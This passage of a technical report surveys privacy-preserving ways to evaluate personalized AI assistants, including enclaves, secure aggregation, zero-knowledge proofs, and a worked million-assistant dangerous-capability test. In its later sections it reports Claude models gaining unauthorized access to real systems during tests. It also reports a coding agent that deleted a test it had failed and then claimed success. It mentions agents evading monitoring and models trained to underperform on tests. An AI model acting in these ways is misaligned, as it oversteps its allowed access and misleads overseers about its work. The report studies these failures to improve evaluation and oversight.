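*Mayfly* (Bian, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes the opposite approach, reducing the data before it leaves the phone. The system estimates cities' transport emissions from the location histories of people who opted in. Each phone adds up its trips for the week by region, direction and type of transport, limits the size of the result and sends it to Google. The server immediately adds it to other phones' results in memory, without first saving it to disk, and later adds noise to the totals. Google used Mayfly to compute more than 4 million statistics from over 500 million devices, with an epsilon of 2 per device per week, or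 104 over a year by simple addition.

People fly much farther than they walk, so noise large enough to hide a long flight would obscure the figures for walking. Mayfly therefore divides each number by a typical large value for that kind of trip, adds noise, and multiplies the totals back up. In tests on a comparable dataset with an epsilon of 2, this cut the average error in trip counts from 19.5% to 2.8%. A safety report that combined the number of harmful answers with minutes spent talking to the assistant would need a similar correction.

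Mayfly also shows how much a small task can improve coverage. An early version ran only on phones that were idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, and it received results from 49% of eligible phones (those with the feature turned on) each week. Requiring only that phones be idle raised this to 76%, and in India from 20% to 64%. Further engineering brought the overall figure to 93%. Mayfly's query takes less than a second to compute. A test that made an assistant answer twenty questions would use more power and probably reach fewer phones.

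Users have to trust Google more with Mayfly than with Recorder's system. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that Mayfly has no rigorous protection against someone logging individual phones' reports before the server adds them up. It relies on access controls and a rule that a second person must approve changes. If those failed, an insider could see a summary of one person's weekly travel. With Recorder, an insider would have to defeat the enclaves first but would then get the full text.

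Analysts using Mayfly also have to decide in advance what the phones should count. Each query covers only data recorded after it starts, so an analyst can't ask about last week. A larger model on the server also can't check the phone's judgments against the original data. This hardly matters for simple facts, such as whether a user reported an answer as harmful, and Mayfly's approach is better for those. But the phone's own model may not be good enough to judge whether a summary was accurate.

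### Adding cryptography in 2026

In May 2026, Google added a protection that doesn't depend entirely on enclaves. Gascón and Raykova (2026) explain in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly find new side channels in enclaves and will probably find more. Their method therefore encrypts each phone's numbers so that the server can add them up but can't decrypt any one of them, even inside an enclave.

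In the earlier example, three phones had 4, 7 and 2 failures. In a simplified version of the new method, each phone adds a secret key to its count. The keys are 30, 45 and 11, so the phones send 34, 52 and 13, which the server adds to get 99. A small committee of phones then helps the server recover the sum of the keys, 86, but not the individual keys. Subtracting 86 from 99 gives the true total of 13. The real method uses much stronger encryption and adds noise, so the server never sees the exact total.

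Google's earlier secure aggregation methods required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages. With the new method, a phone sends its data in a single message and can then disconnect. Only phones serving on a committee have more to do, and a phone rarely serves on one. The calculation still runs inside an enclave, whose attestation lets participants check that the server is following the published protocol. An attacker who broke into the enclave would still have to get past the encryption.

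The first named user is SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content on the phone. Google wants to learn how well its classifiers work without collecting the content that triggered an alert. This evaluation is closer to safety testing than sorting recordings by topic is, but it measures a content filter rather than an assistant's dangerous capabilities.

The new method can't replace the enclave in Recorder, because it only adds numbers, and Gemma has to process the unencrypted transcript to produce them. A developer who wanted the stronger protection would have to run the grader on the phone, where a large model may not fit. SafetyCore has a similar problem. To measure how often a classifier is right, the phone needs a correct label for whether the content was harmful, and Gascón and Raykova don't explain where that label would come from.

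## Attestable Audits: proving which test was run on which model

Google's Recorder system can prove that it added the promised noise, but not which prompt its grading model received. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the test in an enclave, whose hardware signs a record that ties the result to one model, one test program and one set of questions. The Cambridge researchers designed the method for a provider that won't reveal its model's weights and an auditor who won't reveal the questions.

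The record identifies each secret file by its hash, a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can compute. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

### From upload to signed record

An audit works like this:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement that this software created them.
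2. The provider and the auditor each check the statement. The provider then encrypts and uploads the model, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops code hidden in the model or the test from tampering with the rest of the enclave.
4. The test program outputs one overall result.
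5. The enclave hashes the model and the test, and the hardware signs a record linking them to the result. The enclave publishes the record in a transparency log and shuts down.

The paper's pseudocode for step 5 signs the two hashes but not the result, although according to the text the record binds all three. Schnabl and colleagues warn that their listings omit some details, but a real system would have to sign the result too, or somebody could attach a genuine signature to a different score.

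If a model is too large for the enclave, the provider can first have another enclave quantize it, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. That enclave signs a statement that the quantized model came from the original.

After the audit, users can talk to the model through a third enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer could show this statement to a regulator.

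### The Llama prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with the open model Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits per weight). They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, none of which measures a dangerous capability: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (whether the model gives toxic replies).

The table compares a run in the enclave with an ordinary run on the same number of processor cores and one on a graphics processor (GPU). A token is a word or part of a word.

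| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, although it needed a larger and more expensive machine. Running without a GPU raised the cost much more. At the paper's prices, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU run with an ordinary processor run outside the enclave.

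The enclave is still cheap to run. Answering the 750 requests in PS-Bench at 200 tokens each would take about 23 hours and cost about $8.70 in the enclave, compared with 12 minutes and 18 cents on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that include a GPU to cut the overhead to as little as five times. Apple now runs some of its largest models on GPUs with this kind of protection, so the slowness is mostly a limitation of the 2025 prototype.

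The 7.5-point loss of accuracy on MMLU came mainly from quantization and a smaller context window, since the same quantized model scored about as low outside the enclave. Part of the loss came from answers in a format the grader couldn't parse. When only parseable answers were counted, the quantized model scored 57.4%. On ToxicChat, the enclave and GPU results differed by one reply in 500, which is far too small a difference to show whether quantization affects safety.

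Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could deploy the full model and treat the audit of the quantized one as a valid approximation. That seems too lenient for a test of dangerous capabilities. The signature proves that one model came from the other, but the full model may succeed at a task that the quantized one fails.

### What the signature leaves open

Like any attestation, the record can't show that the test is good. The public sees only the test's hash, so in the Cambridge design a regulator and the auditor agree on the program and questions beforehand.

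The prompts and the number of attempts are part of the test program, so the regulator can see how much effort went into drawing out the model's abilities. But the regulator can't know whether better prompts would have produced a higher score. In the prototype, Llama scored 58.9% on the GPU without any examples in the prompt, while its published score with five examples is 66.7%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to prompting. A signed record of 58.9% would be accurate but would understate the model's ability by nearly 8 points. A model trained to do badly on tests would also get a valid record.

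A provider might also repeat an audit until it got a score it liked. The quantized model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on MMLU in three runs on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random sampling of answers. If the provider could withhold the two lower scores, the log would contain only the 52.6%. Requiring both parties to log the hashes of the model and the test before each run would expose the missing results.

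The third enclave shows whether the audited model is the one in use, but only for people whose answers come through it. If the provider serves everyone else from ordinary servers, the record doesn't show which model they get. The hash also covers only the weights, so a new system prompt or tool could change the assistant's behavior without changing the hash.

### Adding a user's memory

The Cambridge design deliberately has no adapted state. Each user session starts with empty memory and no permanent storage, so that one person's prompts can't leak into another's session. Testing a personalized instance would require an extended record, something like this:

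**record = signature over [hash of model, hash of test, hash of memory software and settings, hash of adapted state, result]**

The record should include the settings because they can change the result, as the number of retrieved memories did in PS-Bench. For a paired difference, the enclave would sign both scores in one record.

To show that the test didn't change the memory, the enclave could load it as a read-only file and hash it before and after. Matching hashes would mean that the file hadn't changed, but they wouldn't show where it came from. A bank facing an audit could submit a copy of its assistant's memory with the embarrassing projects removed, and the hashes would still match.

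Even if the copy is accurate, the next saved memory changes the hash, so by evening the record may describe a state that no longer exists. The change could be important, since a single note made some of the agents that Liang and colleagues tested act without permission.

The enclave that serves the user every day could provide a better link by attaching a hash of the current memory to its answers. The user's device could then check whether that version of the memory was the one tested. The enclave in Google's planned memory layer would be well suited to this.

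Publishing these hashes would create a privacy problem. The same file always has the same hash, so anyone who sees the hash in two places can link the two records. Suppose a user forwards an answer with its signed statement to an employer. If the statement contains the memory's hash and the public log lists the same hash next to a test score, the employer can look up how that person's assistant scored.

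An attacker could also use the hash to guess the contents. If a new account's memory file holds only one standard sentence naming the user's illness, an attacker could write that sentence for each disease on a list, hash every version and see which matches. Long histories are much harder to guess, but short ones aren't rare.

Mixing a long random number into the file before hashing prevents guessing, as long as the number stays secret. Using a new number for each test also stops people from linking one record to another. The user could later reveal the number to an investigator to prove which memory the enclave had tested. A log with one line per person would still publish individual scores, so the enclave should keep the separate records inside and publish only noisy totals.

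### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

An enclave's signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produced it. A provider can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show anyone mathematically that it ran a computation correctly, while keeping chosen inputs, such as the model's weights, secret.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how a provider usually proves which model it ran. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that prevents it from swapping them later. It then expresses the model's calculations in whole-number arithmetic. Most of these are very large sums, which a method called sumcheck can verify without adding up all the terms again. Each round uses a random challenge to halve the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a provider that lied about the total would almost certainly fail.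 Other functions are checked against a table of valid inputs and outputs. Proving takes far more computation than running the model, partly because the provider has to account for every intermediate value.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The provider publishes the model's score with a proof and the hash of the weights. A user who doubts an answer can then challenge the provider to prove that it came from the same weights. Random challenges would give some assurance about all answers with much less computation than proving every one.

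In 2024, this was practical only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters. Proving has become much faster since then. The table includes zkLLM, a 2024 system that Xia and colleagues review, and two systems from November 2026: Anthropic's FlashProve and Sable (Solberg, 2026).

| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens processed per second | Hides the weights? |
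|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | 111 | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. These figures are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things.

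Sable's proofs cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $1.56 per 100,000. The Cambridge enclave cost more, even with a model a quarter the size of Sable's, mainly because Sable ran on a GPU. If shorter requests cost the same per token, proving PS-Bench's 750 answers, at 1,000 tokens each including the prompt, would cost about $12, so an auditor could afford to prove a whole test.

The proof applies to the whole-number version of a model, which can behave differently from the original. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Its versions of two newer Qwen models were within 1.6 points of the originals' accuracy on MMLU. The provider also has to serve the whole-number version to its users, or the proof will apply to a model they don't use.

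Neither new system fully replaces an enclave. Sable's proofs leak information about the model, and about 19,000 of them would reveal all the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. An optional mode checks every token in a stored reply by a looser standard. This description of FlashProve comes from Solberg, whose own system competes with it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

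A safety score also needs a proof of the grading. If a model grades the answers, the provider has to prove that model's computation too. South and colleagues add that publishing the proofs for each answer reveals the answers, and that hiding the answers requires another proof that covers the calculation of the score.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to an audit because it proves how well a committed model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. Proving the operations it covers took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. But it measures performance by the model's training objective, which is much simpler to calculate than whether an answer was harmful.

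The biggest difficulty with personalized assistants is that zero-knowledge proofs hide data from the person checking the proof but not from the machine producing it. If the provider's ordinary servers produced the proof, they would have to read the user's memories, which counts as export. A phone couldn't produce the proof itself, because Sable's prover needs up to 188 GB of main memory and a powerful GPU.

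One solution is to generate the proof inside an enclave. Someone who broke into the enclave could then read the memories but couldn't forge a score. The proof could include the hash of the adapted state but, like the signed record, it couldn't show that the user relies on that state.

### Attacks on enclaves and the replies

Some attacks on enclaves need physical access to the server, while others need only control of its software. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, a physical attack that reads traffic between a server's processor and memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an engineer at Ritual, which uses enclaves, reports that the researchers extracted signing keys with about $1,000 of equipment. They then forged an attestation that passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level.

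For an audit, forgery may be worse than a leak. Someone with a stolen key could sign a record of a test that never happened, and the forged record would be indistinguishable from a real one.

The chip makers don't promise protection against this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such physical attacks remain out of scope despite the research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same view and announces no plans for a fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. AMD does sometimes go further than its stated limits, as in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which offers updates against a different physical attack as an extra layer of defense.

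Software attacks matter too, because whoever operates the server controls the software around the enclave. AMD's *SNPeek* responds to a toolkit for measuring what such an operator could learn from side channels. AMD considers these leaks known and out of scope, though its newer chips have features to reduce some of them. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* concerns a reported way to make an enclave lose recent changes to its data, which could corrupt a test result even if nobody read the secrets.

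Both companies effectively leave physical security to the data center. The Ritual engineer considers this reasonable protection against most outsiders, who would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks, but weaker protection against insiders. Insiders are a particular problem for audits because the company operating the server may want a good result. Google's double-blind pilot, for example, ran on Google's own cloud. An assessor worried about forged results would want hardware that the model's provider doesn't control.

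The attestation may not show where the hardware is. According to the same article, the standard attestation for Google's confidential virtual machines proves that the processor is a genuine Intel chip, but not that it is in a Google building. Intel has designed a way for operators to sign a statement that they own the machine, but the tools weren't ready when the article appeared.

The Cambridge prototype runs on Nitro. Only Amazon can issue Nitro attestations, so their origin is clearer. However, according to the article, Nitro lacks the memory encryption of Intel and AMD enclaves and doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Schnabl and colleagues include full memory encryption among their design's protections, so the prototype may be weaker than the design.

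Apple addressed some of these weaknesses when it began using Google's data centers in 2026. Apple says it doesn't rely solely on confidential computing, the industry's name for enclave technology. It keeps a permanent, verifiable list of every Google machine in its system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it also requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors. Apple did this to protect privacy, but the same rules would make audit records harder to forge, because one stolen key wouldn't be enough and an attacker's own machine wouldn't be on the list.

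As another defense, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the whole audit separately on several makes of enclave. A forger would then have to break all of them to make the results agree. But each enclave holds a copy of the secrets, so breaking any one would expose the model, the questions and, with a personalized instance, the user's memories. Repeating the audit therefore makes more sense with invented users than with real ones.

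## A worked design: what an assessor could conclude about a million assistants

An assessor could combine the methods described so far into a single test of a dangerous capability. The design below is original to this report, and any figure without a named source is invented. Most of the parts come from systems that companies built to measure product quality, so their reliability in a safety test is unproven.

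Suppose a company runs an assistant with a million users. Each user's memory is in encrypted storage that only an enclave can open, using a key from the user's phone, as in Google's planned memory layer. The assistant can also work as an agent. In laboratory tests, the base model succeeds at about 10% of a set of simulated break-ins to company networks, which the assessor considers tolerable. The assessor wants to know how many of the million assistants can succeed at most of them because of the notes their users have accumulated.

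### The test from start to finish

1. The company and the assessor publish hashes of the model, the test program and the tasks in a transparency log, with the pass mark and a closing date.
2. The system invites every instance whose user has opted in to testing, which is 400,000 of the million. During the three weeks of the test, 30% of those users' phones (120,000) are available.
3. Each phone checks the enclave's attestation and releases the key. The enclave makes a copy of the memory and works only on the copy. Anything the assistant tries to save goes into a temporary file, which the enclave deletes afterwards.
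4. The enclave draws ten tasks at random from a pool of 200. The assistant gets up to five attempts at each, with the copied memory switched on.
5. In 5,000 randomly chosen instances, the enclave also runs the same tasks with the memory switched off.
6. A short program grades each attempt. Every simulated network hides a password, and the agent succeeds if it finds the password.
7. An instance that solves at least six tasks gets ten new ones. It counts as over the threshold only if it solves at least six again.
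8. The enclaves add up the results, add noise, sign the record and publish it.

The published record contains the number of instances over the threshold, a histogram of paired differences, and the numbers of users who were eligible, who opted in and who finished. With a total epsilon of 1, split evenly between the count and the histogram, the published count will usually be within 6 of the true one, so a true count of 60 would usually be published as a number between 54 and 66.

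The 30% is a guess, but it is similar to the 24% of eligible phones that Google's Japanese keyboard training reached. The share might be higher when a phone only has to release a key, as it was for Mayfly's small queries.

Step 5 needs only a sample because, without memory, instances with the same model version and settings differ only by chance. The 5,000 instances give about 250 results for each task in the pool, and the enclave can subtract their average from any instance's score on the same task. This gives the assessor a steadier baseline than a single run on each instance would, with a small fraction of the computation.

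The second round in step 7 removes lucky results. If the tasks are equally hard and independent, an instance no better than the base model would solve six or more of ten about once in 6,800 tries, which would produce about 18 false alarms among 120,000 instances. Requiring two passes reduces the expected number to almost zero. But an instance that can solve 70% of the tasks passes both rounds only 72% of the time, so the count misses some of the instances it is meant to find.

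### Secret tasks, long tasks and weak prompts

A keyboard test can send its questions to phones without much risk. But if these tasks went to 120,000 phones and one owner in 10,000 had the skill and desire to extract them, 12 people would get them and could pass them on to the company or to attackers.

The tasks stay encrypted outside the enclaves, much as Google's double-blind pilot hid testers' questions from Google. One instance sees at most 20 of the 200 tasks, so a leak from one session would expose at most a tenth of the pool. The assessor could also vary a harmless detail between batches, such as the name of the fictional company, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its batch. The temporary file helps keep the test from creating the danger it is meant to detect, because without it an assistant that worked out a break-in might save the method to its user's memory.

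Phones are also too weak for this work. An agent may need many minutes for one attempt, and the test requires up to 6.25 million attempts before the second round. If each takes ten minutes and one server runs ten at once, the company needs about 200 servers for three weeks. A large provider could manage that but might object to repeating it for every new version.

The simulated networks must actually be cut off from the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The same mistake could be worse with personalized instances, because a user's memory may contain real passwords or details of an employer's network.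 The enclave should therefore block all outgoing connections and replace email, calendars and other tools with simulated versions.

The models in those tests ran without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions, a practice Anthropic describes as standard for such tests. Our assessor should test without them too, since a refusal would otherwise count as inability. The result then describes what an instance could do if someone got around its safeguards, and the signed record has to include that condition explicitly.

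Prompting is harder to get right. A human tester normally reads the model's failed attempts and tries something better, but here nobody is allowed to read them. The assessor has to develop the prompts and tools beforehand on invented users and hope they also work with real memories. Suppose each of 100 instances would solve 60% of the tasks with good prompts and 40% with mediocre ones. About 40 would pass both rounds with good prompts, but only about 3 with mediocre ones. Moderately weak prompts could therefore make the test miss far more instances than the privacy noise does.

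### From 120,000 reports to a million instances

The 60 instances are 0.05% of those that reported. The other 880,000 sent nothing, so the true share over the threshold could be anywhere from 0.006% (60 in a million), if none of them is over it, to 88%, if all of them are. The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds like these for surveys with missing answers. They are correct whatever the reason for the missing data, but here they are nearly useless, because no assessor would change a decision based on a range this wide.

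Each assumption about the missing instances narrows the range. The table leaves out the privacy noise and sampling error.

| Assumption about instances that didn't report | Number over the threshold | Share of the million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 to 880,060 | 0.006% to 88% |
| Unavailable phones match those that reported; refusers could be anything | 200 to 600,200 | 0.02% to 60% |
| Every missing group has between a tenth and ten times the reported rate | 104 to 4,460 | 0.01% to 0.45% |
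| Unavailable phones have half to twice the rate; refusers a tenth to ten times | 160 to 3,340 | 0.016% to 0.33% |
| All missing instances match those that reported | 500 | 0.05% |

Even under the last assumption, chance leaves a range of about 380 to 620. The second row shows that the main difficulty is refusals. Assuming that availability is random removes 280,000 instances from the unknown group but leaves the 600,000 whose users refused.

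An assessor can check the assumption about unavailable phones by choosing 10,000 of them at random and trying to reach them with reminders and a longer deadline. If all 10,000 report and 8 are over the threshold, the estimate for the 280,000 unavailable phones is 224, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 440. This follow-up would be more useful than another 100,000 reports from phones that are easy to reach.

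Nobody can force the refusers to report, but the company can see the size of their encrypted memory files even though it can't read them. Suppose almost all of the 60 instances have very large files, laboratory tests suggest that small files rarely help, and only 18,000 refusers have large files. If small files never push an instance over the threshold, the upper limit falls from 60% to about 1.8%. That assumption could be wrong, since one short note containing the right method might be enough, but researchers can test it.

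The assessor can also work backwards from the share that would make them act, say more than 1% of all instances over the threshold. For the true share to be that high, the missing instances would need a rate of about 1.13%, almost 23 times the reported one. Judging whether a difference that large is believable is easier than guessing the missing rate directly. Such a difference seems unlikely among ordinary users, but not among people who refused because they use the assistant for crime.

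The most tempting mistake is to count missing instances as safe. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's summary of an internal survey had counted a missing response as negative. METR treated this as a significant issue even though it involved only one response. In the million-assistant test, the same mistake would lower the rate from 0.05% to 0.006%, because the assessor would divide the 60 by all million assistants instead of by those that reported.

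### Fabricated reports

Sixty fabricated reports, one for every 2,000 real ones, would double the count. The noise and the usual statistical margins would both be too small to reveal this.

If phones grade themselves, the first danger is that a single phone reports an impossible number. Secure aggregation hides individual reports, so a phone that sends 60 instead of 0 or 1 would go unnoticed. Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh of Stanford University introduced in 2017, prevents this. Each phone splits its number between servers, as in the later two-server design by Apple researchers, and also sends each server part of a mathematical proof that the number is allowed. For a yes-or-no report x, the phone proves that:

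**x × (x − 1) = 0**

The equation x(x − 1) = 0 holds only when x is 0 or 1. The servers check the phone's proof at a random point that the phone couldn't predict, which shows whether the equation holds without revealing x. A phone that sent 60 would have to prove that 60 × 59 is zero, so the servers would almost certainly reject its report.

Prio3, a successor to Prio that the Internet Engineering Task Force has worked to standardize, can similarly check that every bucket in a histogram holds 0 or 1 and that the buckets add up to 1, so a phone can't be counted twice in one report. Apple and Google used Prio for statistics from COVID-19 exposure notification apps, so the method works on ordinary phones.

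These checks have two weaknesses for an assessor. First, they stop one phone from adding 60 to the total, but they don't detect 60 phones that each falsely report 1. Second, one honest server is enough to keep reports private, but the total is reliable only if every server is honest, so a company with an interest in the result shouldn't operate any of them.

Grading inside an enclave makes scores harder to fake, because the phone supplies only the memory and the enclave computes the score. An attacker can still fill 60 accounts with notes on breaking into networks. The enclave would correctly score all 60 instances above the threshold, although no ordinary user has an assistant like these. If used phones cost $100 each, the attack would cost about $6,000, not counting the time to write the notes.

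The assessor can make this more expensive by accepting only genuine devices, one account per device, and accounts that were in regular use before the test was announced. A sudden group of strong results from similar new accounts would be a warning sign, although the noise limits how finely the assessor can divide the data to look for such groups.

Fabrication can also make the assistant look safer. Harmless fake accounts would dilute the reported rate, as fake uploads would in Google's Recorder system. Someone who really uses an assistant for break-ins could also hide it by switching to an empty memory during the test.

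### What the assessor has to believe

To draw a conclusion from the published count, the assessor has to accept a series of claims, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The enclaves ran the agreed test on the agreed model | Signed test record | Strong, unless someone breaks the enclave |
| The noise is the size the company states | Public code and attestation | Strong, with the same exception |
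| The grader was right | The agent found the hidden password or it didn't | Strong here, much weaker for tasks without such a check |
| The memory is the one the user relies on | Matching hashes on everyday answers; planted instances | Moderate |
| The company left out no results | Planted instances; numbers invited and finished | Moderate |
| Few reports came from fake accounts | Checks on devices and account age | Moderate |
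| The prompts brought out most of the ability | Experts' attempts on volunteers' instances | Weak to moderate |
| Missing instances are not much worse | Follow-up of unavailable phones; little for refusers | Weak |
| Passing the test means an instance is dangerous | Research comparing simulated and real attacks | Weak |

The evidence is strongest on how the score was computed and weakest on the people missing from the evaluation and what the score means, so more cryptography would add little.

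**Planted instances** can strengthen several of the moderate claims. Months before the test, the assessor opens 200 ordinary-looking accounts on real phones. The assessor gives half of them notes good enough to put an instance over the threshold and gives the other half harmless notes. Because the assessor owns these accounts, the enclaves can return their individual scores without exposing anyone.

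If all 100 strong instances show up as over the threshold, the test probably misses fewer than 3% of instances like them. If only 90 do, the miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%, and the assessor can adjust a count of 60 to about 67. Planted instances that vanish from the results would suggest that somebody is dropping uploads. (They also appear in the published total, so the assessor has to subtract them.)

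This works only if the company can't recognize the planted accounts and give them special treatment. Even then, the two hundred invented users can show only that the enclaves count correctly, not how many real users have dangerous notes.

**Volunteers who allow full inspection** provide detail that totals lack. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with full records of 8,600 real coding sessions, taken from a public dataset and from the traffic of the nonprofit Transluce. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each appeared in around 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests.

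Volunteers are much less useful for finding rare instances. At a rate of 0.05%, a group of 500 would have a 78% chance of containing none over the threshold. Asking the owners of the 60 instances for permission to look would be more efficient, but a visible request would identify them to the company and reveal to them that their assistant is unusually good at break-ins.

The enclaves could reduce both problems by sending every participant an encrypted message of the same size. Most messages would be blank, but the 60 owners and 600 randomly chosen others would get a request to share their test results. The company couldn't see who had received a request, and only one in eleven recipients would be over the threshold. If 12 of the 60 agreed, the assessor could read 12 real cases and learn whether the notes had supplied the answers, as with the chemist's document, or made the agent more skilled.

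**A gate**, like the one Google proposed for its keyboard, would reduce danger without producing evidence. In this design it could run inside the enclave that normally serves the assistant, where the user couldn't switch it off as easily as on a phone. An instance over the threshold might lose access to network tools until its owner passed an identity check. This would inconvenience security professionals, who have good reasons to keep such notes, and the assessor would need their help to set a sensible rule.

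### What METR learned from evidence the public couldn't see

Outside reviewers of AI companies already face a version of this problem, since they often see more evidence than the public does. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a redacted public version and an internal one, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

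After reading examples missing from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues considered Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public and internal reports had the same overall conclusion, so a reader who saw only that conclusion would have had no reason to rate the monitoring lower.

This is one review of one company, and it concerned monitoring rather than personalized assistants, but it is still good evidence that individual cases can change an expert's judgement when a summary doesn't. In the million-assistant test, the 60 instances might all have copied the same online course into their notes, or they might have reached the threshold in 60 different ways. The published count would be the same in both cases, but one filter could fix only the first problem.

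A second review, in November, shows how much a short conclusion can leave out. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public report put AI's effect on research speed at less than a factor of 2, while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. "Below the threshold" was a fair summary of the central estimate, but it didn't show how close the estimate was. An assessor should therefore ask for the histogram of scores as well as the number of instances above the threshold. If another 3,000 instances solved five tasks out of ten, a slightly better prompt might push many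 of them over it.

The public had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She reasons that the science of these risks is too young for a verdict alone to be useful. Other scientists need the evidence to form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. She accepts that trade secrets and limited time make full transparency impossible.

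A federated test is harder to check, because the assessor hasn't seen the underlying evidence either. Even if the assessor published everything it had, the memories and the agents' attempts would be missing. The assessor can at least publish the method, the results for planted instances, the calculations for missing phones and any cases that users agree to share.

Greater access to the company wouldn't solve this. Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Even with such unusually generous access, an evaluator can't read users' memories if the company builds its assistant so that employees can't.

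Deleting the evidence also prevents anyone from checking it again. Anthropic's first search for unauthorized access covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set from tests that also had internet access. The company found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case of similar severity. It could do this because it still had the transcripts. In the million-assistant test, the enclaves could keep each encrypted transcript for a year, with the key on the user's phone, so that a corrected grader could run on it later. That would give attackers more to steal and require users' consent.

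### What the European rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to requiring outside tests after release. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and companies may comply with the AI Act in other ways instead of signing the code.

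Signatories have to keep gathering information about a model's capabilities and effects once it is on the market. If they use the model in their own products, they have to monitor it there too, which would seem to include an assistant with memory. They also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable released versions, to the models' written reasoning where it is available, and to the versions with the fewest safety measures, which would let an assessor test ability without refusals getting in the way.

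The code also asks for independent evaluations as part of the company's own risk assessment. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, says a company is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could exclude personalized assistants that need independent evaluation. Two base models might have the same benchmark scores and still respond very differently to memory, as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o did in PS-Bench.

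These access rules all concern versions of the model, and none gives evaluators a right to users' memories. Such a right would conflict with the privacy promised to users of the encrypted systems. A company could follow the code by giving evaluators the base model and an empty memory tool, which they could then test with invented users. The code allows a federated test but doesn't require one.

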